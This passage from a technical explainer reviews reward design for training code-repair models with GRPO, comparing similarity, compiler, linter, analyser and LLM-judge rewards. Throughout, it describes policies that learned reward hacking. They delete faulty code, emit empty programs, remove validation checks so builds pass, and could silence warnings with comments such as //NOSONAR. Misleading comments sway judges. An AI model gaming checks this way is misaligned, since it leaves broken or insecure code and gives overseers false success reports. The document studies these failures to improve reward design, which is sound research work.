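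Structural similarity is somewhat informative when averaged over many tasks. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark for code generation, found that models with higher CodeBLEU scores also tended to produce more correct programs, but it warns that the measure may penalise a correct solution with a different approach. Such errors need not distort a ranking of models if they average out. But GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so a similarity reward can rank a correct repair last because its structure is unusual. For repairing reported bugs, Masud and colleagues recommend similarity only as a supplement to tests.

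### Close matches may come from memory

A patch can also match the reference fix because the model has seen that fix before. OpenAI found that, for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified, every frontier model it tested could reproduce the reference fix or quote details of the bug report word for word.

Shen and colleagues use similarity to detect this. Their measure, DiffBLEU, adapts CodeBLEU to patches:

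$$\text{DiffBLEU} = 0.3\,\text{BLEU}(\Delta_r,\Delta_c) + 0.3\,\text{BLEU}_w(\Delta_r,\Delta_c) + 0.2\,\text{Match}_{ast}(C_r,C_c) + 0.2\,\text{Match}_{df}(C_r,C_c)$$

Δ stands for the changed lines and C for the nearby code that affects or depends on them. The subscript r marks the developer's patch and c the model's. The measure keeps added and removed tokens separate, drops comments and replaces literal values with placeholders. If the replaced values include numbers, the near-copy of the `mean_known` fix becomes identical to the reference and scores 1. That is acceptable for a measure meant to detect copying, and the paper notes that a high score doesn't mean a patch is correct.

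Shen and colleagues treat any patch with a similarity score above 0.75 as probably memorised. They checked this threshold against human labels on 100 separate bugs. The labels confirmed that every patch above it was similar, and only 1.1% of the patches below it were. They then applied the threshold to SEC-bench, a set of 300 publicly known security bugs. On average, 25% of the patches by three coding agents were above it. When the same underlying models saw only the faulty code and couldn't explore the project, the average was 11%.

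Similarity to the reference fix alone can't prove memorisation, because some bugs have one obvious short repair. When Rajan searched for wrong patches without including the reference fix in the prompt, 31% of the patches that passed the tests still matched that fix. Rajan's explanation is that a small reference fix is also the shortest patch that passes.

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench, a set of 213 tasks, to make recalling known fixes less useful. They moved old security bugs into newer versions of the same projects, rewrote the surrounding code, and prepared new reference fixes by hand. They also chose bugs whose cause lies outside the functions listed in the crash report. The share of patches above the threshold fell to between 0% and 1.4%, and about 40% of patches scored 0 because they changed entirely different places from the reference fix. Part of the fall may be because these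 bugs are harder.

Many of the patches on PatchBench were wrong, so their low similarity to the reference fix was often deserved. But Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, solved 59.2% of the tasks, and none of its patches had a similarity score above 0.75. A task counted as solved only if a patch stopped every related crash, gave the same results as the reference fix on harmless inputs, and passed the project's working tests. If the reward had required a score above 0.75, none of these repairs would have earned it.

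## What does a model learn when a compiler or linter decides the reward?

A compiler, linter or static analyser can score a patch without a reference fix, so a correct repair doesn't lose reward for differing from one. But a patch can pass these tools' checks without fixing the fault. A correct repair has to compile, for example, but plenty of wrong code compiles too.

The five rollouts for `mean_known` all compile, and so did the faulty original. If the reward is 1 for compiling, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. A linter does slightly better if it warns about unused arguments, because the stub never uses `values`. If a clean report earns 1 and a warning earns 0, the stub gets an advantage of −2.0 and the other four rollouts get +0.5 each. Training then encourages the unchanged code, the comment and the wrong near-copy as much as the correct fix.

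The fault in `mean_known` appears only when the program runs, so compiling the code doesn't show whether a repair worked. Rewarding a model based on a tool's output can do more harm when the tool does report the fault, because there is usually an easy way to remove the report without fixing the fault.

### Deleting the error

This C++ program should add up three prices and print the total.

```cpp
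#include <iostream>
#include <vector>

int main() {
    std::vector<int> prices = {4, 7, 9};
    int total = 0;
    for (int p : prices) {
        totl += p;
    }
    std::cout << total << "\n";
}
```

It doesn't compile, because no variable called `totl` exists. The table shows five possible rollouts, with a reward of 1 for code that compiles and 0 for code that doesn't.

| Patch | Result | Reward | Advantage |
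|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the name to `total` | Prints 20 | 1 | +0.82 |
| Deletes the line `totl += p;` | Prints 0 | 1 | +0.82 |
| Adds `int totl = 0;` before the loop | Prints 0 | 1 | +0.82 |
| Adds a comment | Doesn't compile | 0 | −1.22 |
| Changes nothing | Doesn't compile | 0 | −1.22 |

The compiler rejects the unchanged code and the comment, the two trivial edits a similarity reward is most likely to overrate. But it accepts the deletion and the useless new variable as well as the real repair.

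The policy may not learn the three successful edits equally well, even though they earn the same reward. Correcting the name requires some understanding of the program, while deleting the line requires only the line number in the error message and works for many kinds of error. Suppose that four of eight rollouts attempt a real repair and two of those compile, while the other four delete the line and all compile. The average advantage is −0.58 for the attempted repairs and +0.58 for the deletions. The update reinforces the two successful repairs but moves the policy towards deletion overall.

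If deleting one line causes a new error, the policy can delete more. An empty `main` function compiles whatever the task was.

### The CCrepairBench experiment

Sun and colleagues' work on C++ is the clearest published case of a policy that learned this. They built their tasks from Microsoft's list of C++ compiler errors, collecting the description and example code for each error and using a language model to complete the fragments into whole files. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then wrote more programs designed to trigger each error. The team compiled every program and kept it only if Qwen3-32B judged that the compiler's message matched the intended error. They used the free compiler GCC for training, so they removed types of error that only Microsoft's compiler reports.

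The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For each patch, the judge read the faulty code, the error message and the proposed repair, and chose one of four labels:

- Genuine Fix: the patch resolves the error and keeps the program's original logic.
- Trivial Deletion: the patch gets the code to compile by removing the offending part.
- Excessive Modification: the patch changes more than the error requires.
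- Invalid Fix: the patch leaves the error in place or introduces a new one.

The reward has two parts:

$$R = S_{\text{judge}} + S_{\text{compile}}$$

$$S_{\text{judge}} = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if the label is Genuine Fix} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$S_{\text{compile}} = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if } S_{\text{judge}} > 0 \text{ and the code compiles} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

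The model earns no reward unless the judge accepts its edit. A deletion earns 0 even if it compiles, while an accepted repair earns 0.5 if it fails to compile and 1 if it compiles.

To measure the judge's effect, the team changed how much of the total reward of 1 came from the judge. They also trained a version by supervised fine-tuning on about 14,000 repairs written by Qwen3-32B.

| Training | Compiled | Judged genuine |
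|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 49.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.2% | 62.1% |
| Judge's share 0 | 97.0% | 0.9% |
| Judge's share 0.1 | 33.5% | 27.6% |
| Judge's share 0.5 (full reward) | 81.9% | 70.8% |
| Judge's share 0.9 | 81.1% | 69.4% |

When the judge's share of the reward was zero, the policy's code almost always compiled but almost never repaired anything. Deletions made up 96% of the successful compilations, or about 93% of all outputs. Before training, the model had produced genuine fixes about half the time, so it had learned from this reward to stop repairing code.

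The published formula can't have produced this result. It adds the compilation bonus only when the judge's score is above zero, so with a judge's share of zero every rollout would get a reward of 0 and the policy would learn nothing. Since the compilation rate rose from 63.9% to 97.0%, this run must have rewarded compilation without that condition. The comparison with the full reward therefore combines the effects of removing the judge's points and removing the condition.

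The 0.1 setting is harder to explain, because it left the policy worse than the untrained model on both measures. If the gate was in place, deletions would still earn nothing and a genuine fix that compiles would still earn the most, so the policy should have improved. If it was not, compilation alone would earn 0.9, so the compilation rate should have risen as it did in the zero setting, but it fell by almost half. Sun and colleagues offer no explanation and give only one result per setting, so the training run may simply have failed. The result is therefore weak evidence that giving the judge a small share of the reward is worse than giving it none.

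The results for 0.5 and 0.9 are nearly the same, as expected given the gate. The split affects only patches that the judge labels genuine but that don't compile, which receive 0.5 under one split and 0.9 under the other. If a group contains no such patch, all its rewards are 0 or 1 and the split makes no difference.

After training with the full reward, at least 11.1% of the policy's outputs still compiled without being genuine fixes, compared with at least 14.0% before training. But the trained policy did about as well as Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which is nine times its size and scored 78.3% and 71.1%.

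The same judge gives the reward and measures success, so the policy may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and the 70.8% would then be too high. This weakness matters less for the collapse in the zero setting, because the reward there gave the policy no incentive to sway the judge either way, and a few wrong labels are far from enough to explain a fall from 49.9% to 0.9%. In a check on 100 repairs, the judge also agreed with human experts about as well as they agreed with one another.

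Deletion was probably unusually easy in these tasks because each one is a single complete file, so no other part of a project depends on the code that the policy removes. In a larger C++ project, deleting a function often causes new errors in the files that call it. Even so, in a study at Tencent, *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) found that a compile-only reward briefly increased compilation but did not increase correct repairs.

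### Lint warnings at ByteDance

Linters often warn about problems in code that compiles and mostly works, such as an unused import or an unchecked error. *BitsAI-Fix* (Li, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that resolves these warnings at ByteDance. More than 5,000 developers there have used it, and it has resolved over 12,000 warnings. The team trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with GRPO on 20,000 Go examples covering 198 kinds of warning.

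When the project started, the team had no accepted repairs to use as references. Building whole projects for every rollout would have been too slow, so they cut each example down to the faulty code and what it depends on. A language model wrote stand-ins for outside packages. They kept an example only if this reduced version compiled and the linter still gave the original warning. They then had another model, DeepSeek-R1, attempt each example eight times, and dropped those it solved every time as too easy.

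For these examples, which make up about 16,000 of the 20,000, the reward works as follows:

1. A patch that compiles earns 0.3. If it doesn't compile, it earns nothing for correctness either.
2. If the linter no longer gives the warning, the patch earns another 0.7.
3. The program subtracts 0.1 for each edit that is malformed or can't be applied, and 0.1 for each edit beyond the one it expects per warning.

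A patch that deletes the flagged code can earn the full reward of 1.0 if the rest still compiles. The original code compiles, so a well-formed edit that changes nothing, or only adds a comment, earns 0.3. If two of eight rollouts make such an edit and the other six break the code, the two each get an advantage of +1.73, the same as two complete repairs would get if the other six failed.

The team recognised that passing these checks doesn't guarantee a correct repair. They say that the model tends towards changes that satisfy the compiler and the linter instead of real fixes, and that this limits what the training can achieve. They give no count of such changes. Their answer was to release the system on a small scale and collect the repairs that developers accepted. About 4,000 training examples come from this feedback. For these, the 0.7 depends on similarity to the accepted repair, and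 the reward for correctness becomes

$$r = 0.3 + 0.7 \cdot F_\beta$$

for code that compiles. Here F_β is a score from 0 to 1 that combines two shares: how much of the patch appears in the accepted repair, and how much of the accepted repair appears in the patch.

This brings back the problems of comparing with a single reference, though they may be milder here. The team counts a suggestion as accepted only if the developer's merged change contains all of it. When the reference is an accepted suggestion, an earlier version of the same model wrote it, so its wording is probably closer to the policy's than a human's repair would be. The similarity term should also discourage deletion, unless the accepted repair was a deletion, as it should be for an unused import.

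### What the ByteDance figures measure

Li, Long and colleagues compared three versions of the reward on 2,271 test examples. The first gave 1 for a complete fix and 0 otherwise. The second added the 0.3 for compilation, and the third also subtracted points for extra edits.

| Model | Accuracy | Redundant patches |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.76% | 10.00% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65.48% | 9.25% |
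| Points for complete fixes only | 82.78% | 6.21% |
| Plus 0.3 for compiling | 84.02% | 7.62% |
| Plus a penalty for extra edits | 84.68% | 1.72% |

A patch counts as redundant if it contains more edits than there are warnings. The penalty clearly reduced the number of such patches, from about 173 to 39. It also raised accuracy by 0.66 percentage points, or 15 examples out of 2,271, but chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

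The bigger problem is that accuracy is measured with the same checks that the reward uses for most of the training data. A patch counts as accurate if it compiles and the linter no longer gives the original warning, so if the policy had learned to delete the flagged code, the deletions would count as successes. The rise from 53.76% to 84.68% shows that the policy got better at passing the checks, but not how many of its patches were good repairs.

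Some independent evidence comes from senior engineers, who reviewed repairs from the live system each week and judged 73.70% of them correct at first. The figure rose to 84.80% as the team retrained the model on developers' feedback. An engineer reading a patch would normally notice deletions or silenced warnings, so the final policy is unlikely to have relied mainly on them.

84.68% and 84.80% are probably close by coincidence, since they measure different things. The live system runs the linter on every patch and retries up to three times if the warning remains, and developers see only patches that pass. If the engineers reviewed those patches, about 26% of them were wrong at the start, and about 15% were still wrong at the end.

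The 11-point improvement fits the team's reason for adding developer feedback, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the similarity reward, because the same updates also added training data from real use of the system. The team didn't train a version on the new data with only the compiler and linter as the reward, which would have separated the two effects.

### Builds that pass because a check is gone

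Besides compiling code, a build fetches the packages a project depends on, assembles the program and often runs checks on the result. A patch can therefore make a build succeed by removing either faulty code or a check.

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair*, Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on failed builds at LinkedIn. They collected about 1,000 cases in several languages, and 81% of the errors concerned dependencies, such as a package with an incompatible version. The policy, based on Qwen3-32B, could read and write files, upgrade packages, run commands and start new builds.

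In their full system, a repair succeeds only if the build passes and a judge approves the change. Part of the judge's job is to guard against weakened tests by checking that the patch hasn't reduced test coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests exercise. The full system was too slow for reinforcement learning, so the team built a simpler version for training, turned off the judge, and checked some of the patches by hand.

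After 1,000 training steps in the simpler environment, the policy repaired 24% of the test problems, compared with 17% for the original model. Builds made up 71% of its actions and package upgrades another 14%, a sensible strategy when most errors come from dependencies. It also learned to repeat builds that might have failed because of a temporary server problem.

When the team continued training to 3,000 steps, the policy raised its success rate to 65% by removing validation code. Zhu and colleagues don't break down the 65%, so the share of real repairs among the successful builds is unknown. They conclude that the reward needs to be stronger and suggest using a judge.

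This example is more realistic than the C++ experiment because it involves real company projects and a policy about twenty times as large. It also shows that the problem can appear late in training. At 1,000 steps, the policy had made modest gains and behaved reasonably. By 3,000 steps, it would have looked greatly improved to anyone who checked only the success rate.

The judge was meant to catch lost test coverage, so it might have prevented this, but the team never trained a policy with it switched on. When they tested the policy in the full system, with the judge active, it did only slightly better than the original model. They attribute this to differences between the two environments. The judge was one of several differences, so the result is weak evidence about the judge itself.

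### Security analysers as a reward

In their survey, Masud and colleagues found that research on vulnerability repair has mostly used similarity or a trained verifier as the reward, rather than static analysers that look for security flaws. Most of the evidence on analysers as rewards comes from a related task, in which the policy writes new code from a description.

A model rewarded for avoiding warnings can learn to write no code, since that is the simplest way to avoid them. In early experiments for *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a policy only when their analyser found no problem in its code, and it learned to produce programs that were empty or contained only comments. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) similarly found that a policy trained with Amazon's analyser CodeGuru learned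 that an answer without code always counts as secure. They changed the reward so that a secure answer earns 1 only if it contains code. A refusal without code earns 0.8, because the policy should refuse some malicious requests.

Yao and colleagues also measured how much such a reward reduces the amount of working code models produce. In one experiment, they trained models of three sizes using only MyPy to measure quality. MyPy checks Python programs for missing or inconsistent type information.

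| Model size | Passed the tests, before and after | Passed MyPy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.7%, then 4.4% | 21.8%, then 99.8% |
| 3 billion | 49.9%, then 46.6% | 14.1%, then 93.8% |
| 7 billion | 59.0%, then 56.5% | 15.8%, then 94.4% |

The smallest model lost more than three quarters of its working solutions, while the two larger ones lost very few. A likely reason is that larger models can easily add correct type information, so they gain less by abandoning the task. If so, the extent to which a tool reward leads to empty or trivial code depends partly on how hard it is for the policy to solve the task properly. The C++ result fits this explanation, since that policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and could repair only about half of its tasks before training.

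Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, decided against analysers altogether, for three reasons:

- An analyser covers only certain flaws and languages, so it misses the rest.
- Running one on thousands of rollouts takes too long.
- Many analysers need a program that compiles, while a training task may ask for a single function.

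Liu, Diwan and colleagues partly solved the second problem by combining many answers into one request to CodeGuru, which let them check thousands of answers in under a minute.

Wu and colleagues trained a model to detect flaws and used it as the reward, but empty code would score just as well. They therefore subtracted 2 points from any answer less than about half as long as the original model's. When they removed this rule, the share of working code rose by 0.82 percentage points, perhaps because another part of the reward still favoured answers with a structure similar to the original. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the length rule was needed to prevent empty code.

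An analyser can also be a poor reward for a policy that does write full programs. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 3 and 7 billion parameters on several security rewards, including their own system, which attacks the program and examines what happens when it runs, and Yao and colleagues' analyser. Every policy learned to score well on its own reward, but those trained with the analyser did worse on separate tests of whether the code worked and was secure.

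In another experiment, Le and colleagues gave a model feedback from the analyser CodeQL and let it revise its code over five rounds, without training. The share of programs that CodeQL rated secure rose by 5.0 percentage points, and the share that passed the hidden tests rose by 6.7. Feedback from the researchers' own system raised the share that passed the hidden tests by 25.2 points. CodeQL found too few of the flaws to help much, and the model wasn't fooling it much.

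### Silencing a warning

When the task is to remove a warning from existing code, the policy can suppress the warning without fixing the flaw. Many analysers let a programmer do this with a comment. *CodeCureAgent* notes that in SonarQube, a Java analyser, the comment `//NOSONAR` suppresses every warning on its line. An annotation can suppress one kind of warning throughout a class, including in code added later. If the reward depends only on whether the warning is gone, adding the comment earns as much as fixing the flaw.

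The training runs above include cases of deletion, empty programs and removed checks, but no reported case of a policy learning to write suppression comments. A policy could learn to do so because these comments can stop a tool from reporting a problem. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) found security scanners that report nothing on a line with such a comment, although the underlying analyser has an option to ignore suppression comments.

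Turning on that option blocks the simplest version of the trick, but a policy could still rewrite the code so that the analyser no longer recognises the flaw. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (2026) found that natural-looking rewrites by a language model could remove 26.2% of CodeQL's alerts on real flaws while leaving the flaws in place.

Ignoring suppression comments also means that a policy earns no reward for correctly suppressing a false alarm. It can earn the reward only by changing code that had no fault.

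## Can a language-model judge tell a real repair from a cosmetic one?

A compiler or linter can report only that an error or warning is gone. A judge reads the patch, so it can notice that the message disappeared because the policy deleted the faulty line. But it normally reads without running anything, and its verdict depends on what else developers show it. They use three main designs:

- A reference judge sees the reference fix and decides whether the patch does the same thing.
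- A task-only judge sees the bug report or the faulty code, and decides whether the patch solves the problem. Sun and colleagues' judge for C++ works this way.
- A rubric judge sees a written list of criteria (a rubric) and decides which of them the patch meets. The score is the weighted share of criteria met.

The table lists mistakes that each could make on the five rollouts for `mean_known`.

| Rollout | Reference judge | Task-only judge | Rubric judge |
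|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged code | Unlikely to accept an empty patch | Could see no fault if the bug report is vague | Gives credit for criteria that the old code already met |
| Comment | Unlikely to accept it, unless the comment misleads it | Could believe a comment that claims to handle the crash | Gives the same credit as for unchanged code |
| Stub | Could accept it because it also contains `return 0` | Could accept it because the crash is gone | Gives credit for stopping the crash |
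| Different correct fix | Could reject it because it looks different | Could reject the answer 0 if the report doesn't ask for it | Could mark it down if a criterion asks for an `if` statement |
| Wrong near-copy | Could overlook the one wrong character | Could take the new check for a correct one | Could mark the crash as fixed |

### Judging against the reference fix

The reward in *Nemotron-Cascade* combines a reference judge with three fixed rules:

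$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the patch matches the reference fix exactly} \\ 0 & \text{if the patch leaves the code unchanged} \\ -1 & \text{if the program can't parse the patch} \\ P(\text{yes}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward, P(yes), comes from Kimi-Dev-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters. The training program asks the model whether the patch and the reference fix are equivalent, and P(yes) is the probability it gives to "yes". The NVIDIA team wanted a reward that doesn't require running code because managing a separate environment for each project had limited earlier training sets to around 10,000 tasks.

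A probability gives the policy more to learn from than a plain yes or no, but it also creates small differences between worthless patches. Suppose that 15 of 16 rollouts leave the code unchanged and the other adds a comment. A judge that is almost certain the comment fixes nothing might still give it a P(yes) of 0.01. GRPO then gives the comment an advantage of +3.87 and the unchanged code −0.26. Setting every score below 0.5 to zero would prevent this, since all 16 rollouts would then earn the same reward.

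The team tested that change and also compared the judge with text similarity. They started from a 14-billion-parameter model and trained it with 8 rollouts per task. Every run used the same fixed rules, so unchanged code never earned a reward. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified problems that each model solved, averaged over four attempts per problem. In one condition the model received the files that needed changing, and in the other, four files chosen by a retrieval system.

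| Reward | Correct files given | Files retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| Text similarity | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Text similarity, scores below 0.5 set to 0 | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Judge | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Judge, scores below 0.5 set to 0 | 42.9% | 42.1% |

The judge beats plain text similarity by 0.4 percentage points (about 2 problems out of 500) with the correct files and by 1.1 points (5 or 6 problems) with retrieved files. Setting low scores to zero raised results with text similarity by 0.2 and 0.4 points and lowered results with the judge by 0.1 and 0.2. The team concludes that a low score from the judge still carries useful information, while a low text similarity is mostly noise. That may be true, but each of these changes amounts to two problems or fewer.

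In another experiment in the same paper, the team kept the judge's reward and varied the maximum prompt length in the training data from 16,000 to 40,000 tokens. The results ranged from 42.8% to 44.1% with the correct files and from 41.5% to 42.7% with retrieved ones. Changing the prompt length therefore affected the results at least as much as replacing text similarity with a judge. The paper doesn't count trivial edits, so its comparison of the two rewards can't show whether the judge reduced them.

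*PATCHEVAL* (2025), a benchmark of real security flaws, compared reference judges' verdicts with the results of running known attacks and unit tests on the patched programs. The verdicts matched the test results about 80% of the time. In some of the mismatches, the judge rejected a working repair because it was written differently from the reference fix, which is also the main weakness of text similarity.

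*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a benchmark of crashes in the Linux kernel, reports a higher figure, with its judge agreeing about 90% of the time with other researchers' manual comparisons of generated patches and developers' fixes for 79 bugs. The paper also describes patches that stop a crash without repairing the fault. In one pattern, the patch sets a variable to a valid value and continues when the code should return an error. A judge that sees the developer's fix has a good chance of catching this because that fix returns the error.

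A judge that can read more of the project may still misunderstand the code. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), a judge could explore the whole codebase before deciding whether a patch was equivalent to the reference fix. One of its typical errors was to assume what a function did instead of tracing how it would run. The wrong near-copy of `mean_known` would get past a judge that made this error.

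### Judging from the task alone

A judge given the task but not the reference fix can't penalise a repair for differing from that fix. But it has to infer what a correct repair would do, and human experts often disagree about that.

Sun and colleagues checked their judge against five software engineers, who each labeled 100 repairs using the same four labels, from Genuine Fix to Invalid Fix. The team treated the most common label for each repair as correct and calculated the judge's F1 score for each label. This score is high only if the judge gives the label to most of the repairs that deserve it and to few that don't. The judge's average score across the four labels was 0.602. To measure agreement among the engineers, the team treated each engineer's labels in turn as correct and scored the others against them. This gave 0.592, with a chance level of 0.25.

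A hundred repairs are far too few to separate 0.602 from 0.592. The comparison also seems to favour the judge. A majority vote is less affected by individual mistakes, so it is easier to agree with than one expert's labels. An expert scored against the majority would probably have done better than 0.592.

Agreement of about 0.6 is well above chance but modest, which limits what we can learn from the judge's verdicts. Many repairs may have no clear right label, perhaps because engineers differ on how much change an error requires. No one can show that a judge is right about those repairs, and a policy trained on its verdicts learns one view of them. After training, the judge called 70.8% of repairs genuine, and that figure is uncertain for the same reason.

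The published average also doesn't show how often the judge calls a deletion a Genuine Fix. For trivial edits this is the most important error, because only a Genuine Fix earns a reward. If the judge confuses a deletion with an invalid fix, the reward doesn't change.

More recent results on larger projects are worse. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gave three judges the bug reports and patches for 250 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from 35 public submissions that used the same agent program with different models and settings. The table shows the median error rates across those submissions, measured against test results.

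| Judge | Failed patches accepted | Range across submissions | Working patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% |

Suppose that one of eight rollouts works and GPT-6 Sol judges all eight with these error rates. On average, it would accept 0.8 working patches and 2.8 failed ones. Nearly four in five of the patches that training reinforces would then be wrong. The true share may be lower, because some of SWE-bench's tests reject correct repairs.

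In Li's results, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the submissions more often than those from the weaker half, by 21 to 26 percentage points on the same problems. Eight configurations of another agent program, OpenHands, showed the same pattern. This is worrying for training because a policy becomes stronger as it trains, so a fixed judge might accept a growing share of its failures. That is an inference, since Li compared finished systems and didn't follow a single policy over time.

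The judges were also more likely to accept a failed patch when few other submissions had solved the problem. The estimated difference was 38 to 48 points between problems that no other submission solved and problems that all of them solved. Flawed tests may explain part of this difference, because a problem whose tests reject correct repairs will also look hard. A group of rollouts is most likely to contain no working patch when the problem is hard, so a single mistaken acceptance can then decide what the policy learns.

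### Comments, names and explanations

Adding a comment can change a judge's verdict on a program even though it can't repair the program. Moon, Hwang and colleagues measured this effect on solutions to programming contest problems in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025). They took 200 problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, and removed all comments. They then made changes that didn't affect the programs' behaviour, and asked six models to judge the solutions without a reference or tests.

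The table shows how often four of the judges accepted incorrect Python programs. In one version, the team added the comment "correct code" at the top. In another, they replaced the variable names with random 24-letter strings.

| Judge | Original | With the comment | With random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 49.0% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 34.7% | 31.0% |
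| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% | 41.9% | 18.1% |

Both changes are cosmetic, and both made every judge in the table more likely to accept wrong code. The comment also made the judges more likely to accept correct code, so they were probably giving weight to its claim. Comments suggesting that an expert had written the program had much smaller and less consistent effects.

A misleading comment can also make a judge reject correct code. When a comment described the wrong task, GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Python programs fell from 84.7% to 60.5%. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding eight raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's acceptance of incorrect Python programs from 36.5% to 53%.

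Moon and colleagues asked Gemini to write test cases before deciding whether a program was correct. The "correct code" comment still raised Gemini's acceptance of incorrect programs from 30.3% to 37.0%. The new instructions also made Gemini stricter in general, lowering its acceptance of correct programs from 79.7% to 63.8%.

In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges reject correct code. They took correct programs that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had both accepted and rewrote each one without changing what it does. Even the better judge then rejected 21% of the Java programs and 36% of the Python ones. A judge given only the task can therefore penalise wording too, though unlike a text-similarity score it does not compare the code with a fixed reference.

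The judges in these two studies are old by now, and they read whole programs rather than patches. Li tested whether newer judges are swayed by the message an agent usually writes at the end of its work to explain what it has fixed. In an experiment with 21 submissions and 100 problems, Li randomly varied whether the judge saw this message, with a placebo version for comparison. Seeing it didn't make any of the three judges accept more failed patches. Newer judges may be harder to sway, or a claim beside the patch may have less influence than one inside the code. Even without any message, however, the judges accepted a large share of failed patches.

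A developer can avoid part of the problem by showing the judge only the patch, without the policy's reasoning or closing message. Comments and names are harder to leave out because they are part of the patch.

### Judging against written criteria

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, divide the judge's question into smaller ones. An agent first explores the project and writes criteria of four types: whether the patch changes the right places and no more, whether it does what the bug report asks, whether it avoids harm such as weakened tests, and whether it should behave correctly when it runs. Each criterion i has a weight wᵢ from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). A judge then reads the patch and sets sᵢ to 1 if it meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

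$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A short rubric for `mean_known` could look like this. The judge in this example makes no mistakes.

| Criterion | Weight | Unchanged code or comment | Stub | Different correct fix | Wrong near-copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't crash if every entry is `None` | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Returns the average if any value is known | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Changes nothing outside the function | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
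| Doesn't weaken tests or add dependencies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.25 |

The correct fix gets the highest score, but the three trivial edits score exactly the group's average, so their advantage is 0 and training doesn't discourage them. If the group doesn't contain the correct fix, their advantage rises to +0.58 and training encourages all three. Much of a rubric describes what a patch shouldn't break, and a patch that does nothing satisfies that part.

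Raghavendra and colleagues used their rubrics to choose the best of 16 patches for each problem in SWE-bench Verified. The table compares this method with other ways of choosing, for patches written by two models.

| How the final patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Judge comparing with a fix written by an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |
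| Task-only judge | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric judge | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Best possible choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric judge did best with both models, beating the task-only judge by 3.5 and 4.0 points. The judge that compared patches with another fix did slightly worse than the task-only judge, but a model wrote that fix, and it could be wrong. These results concern choosing among finished patches and don't show how well a rubric would work as a reward, when the policy can adapt to it.

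The team also looked at patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. On 100 problems, they had GPT-5 classify the criteria these patches failed. It classified 54% of the failures as useful, most often because the patch had missed the underlying cause or an unusual case, and the other 46% as not useful, for instance because a criterion required one particular way of making the repair.

Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce that problem in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*. They told the agent to write only criteria that any correct repair could meet. The agent was given the number of lines the reference fix changed, to set the approximate length of the rubric, but not the fix itself. They tested the method on 7,291 patches by 15 systems.

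In problems with both passing and failing patches, the rubric scored a passing patch above a failing one for the same problem 82.6% of the time, averaged across problems and counting ties as half. Chance would be 50%. GRPO also compares attempts at the same task, so this measure helps show how a rubric might work as a reward. The rubric scored every passing patch above every failing one in 27% of the problems, but did no better than chance in 9%.

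Failing patches still scored 0.513 on average, and 17.9% of them scored at least as high as the average passing patch. Some of these high scores may be deserved. In one problem from the web framework Django, the task was to stop a crash, but the tests also required a particular return value that wasn't in the bug report. All 15 systems failed the tests, though nine of their patches met every criterion.

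The criteria about avoiding harm hardly distinguished passing patches from failing ones. On their own they scored 0.583, while each of the other types scored 0.76 to 0.77. Gerek and colleagues' explanation is that a patch can avoid harm without fixing anything, which the `mean_known` example also suggests.

They also tested whether the rubrics give higher scores to repairs that resemble the reference fix. They replaced names, numbers and text values with placeholders, and measured how many of the reference fix's three-token sequences each passing patch contained. They counted a patch as written differently if it contained fewer than half of these sequences, as 38% of passing patches did. These patches scored higher than a failing patch with probability 0.763, compared with 0.872 for the rest. They therefore lost the comparison about 24% of the time, nearly twice as often as passing patches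 that resembled the reference.

Even a rubric whose author never sees the reference fix can penalise a different correct repair. The gap was widest for criteria about which parts of the code to change. The agent that wrote the rubric may have made the most obvious place for a repair a requirement. It may also have remembered the original fix, because the problems were public before its model was trained. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

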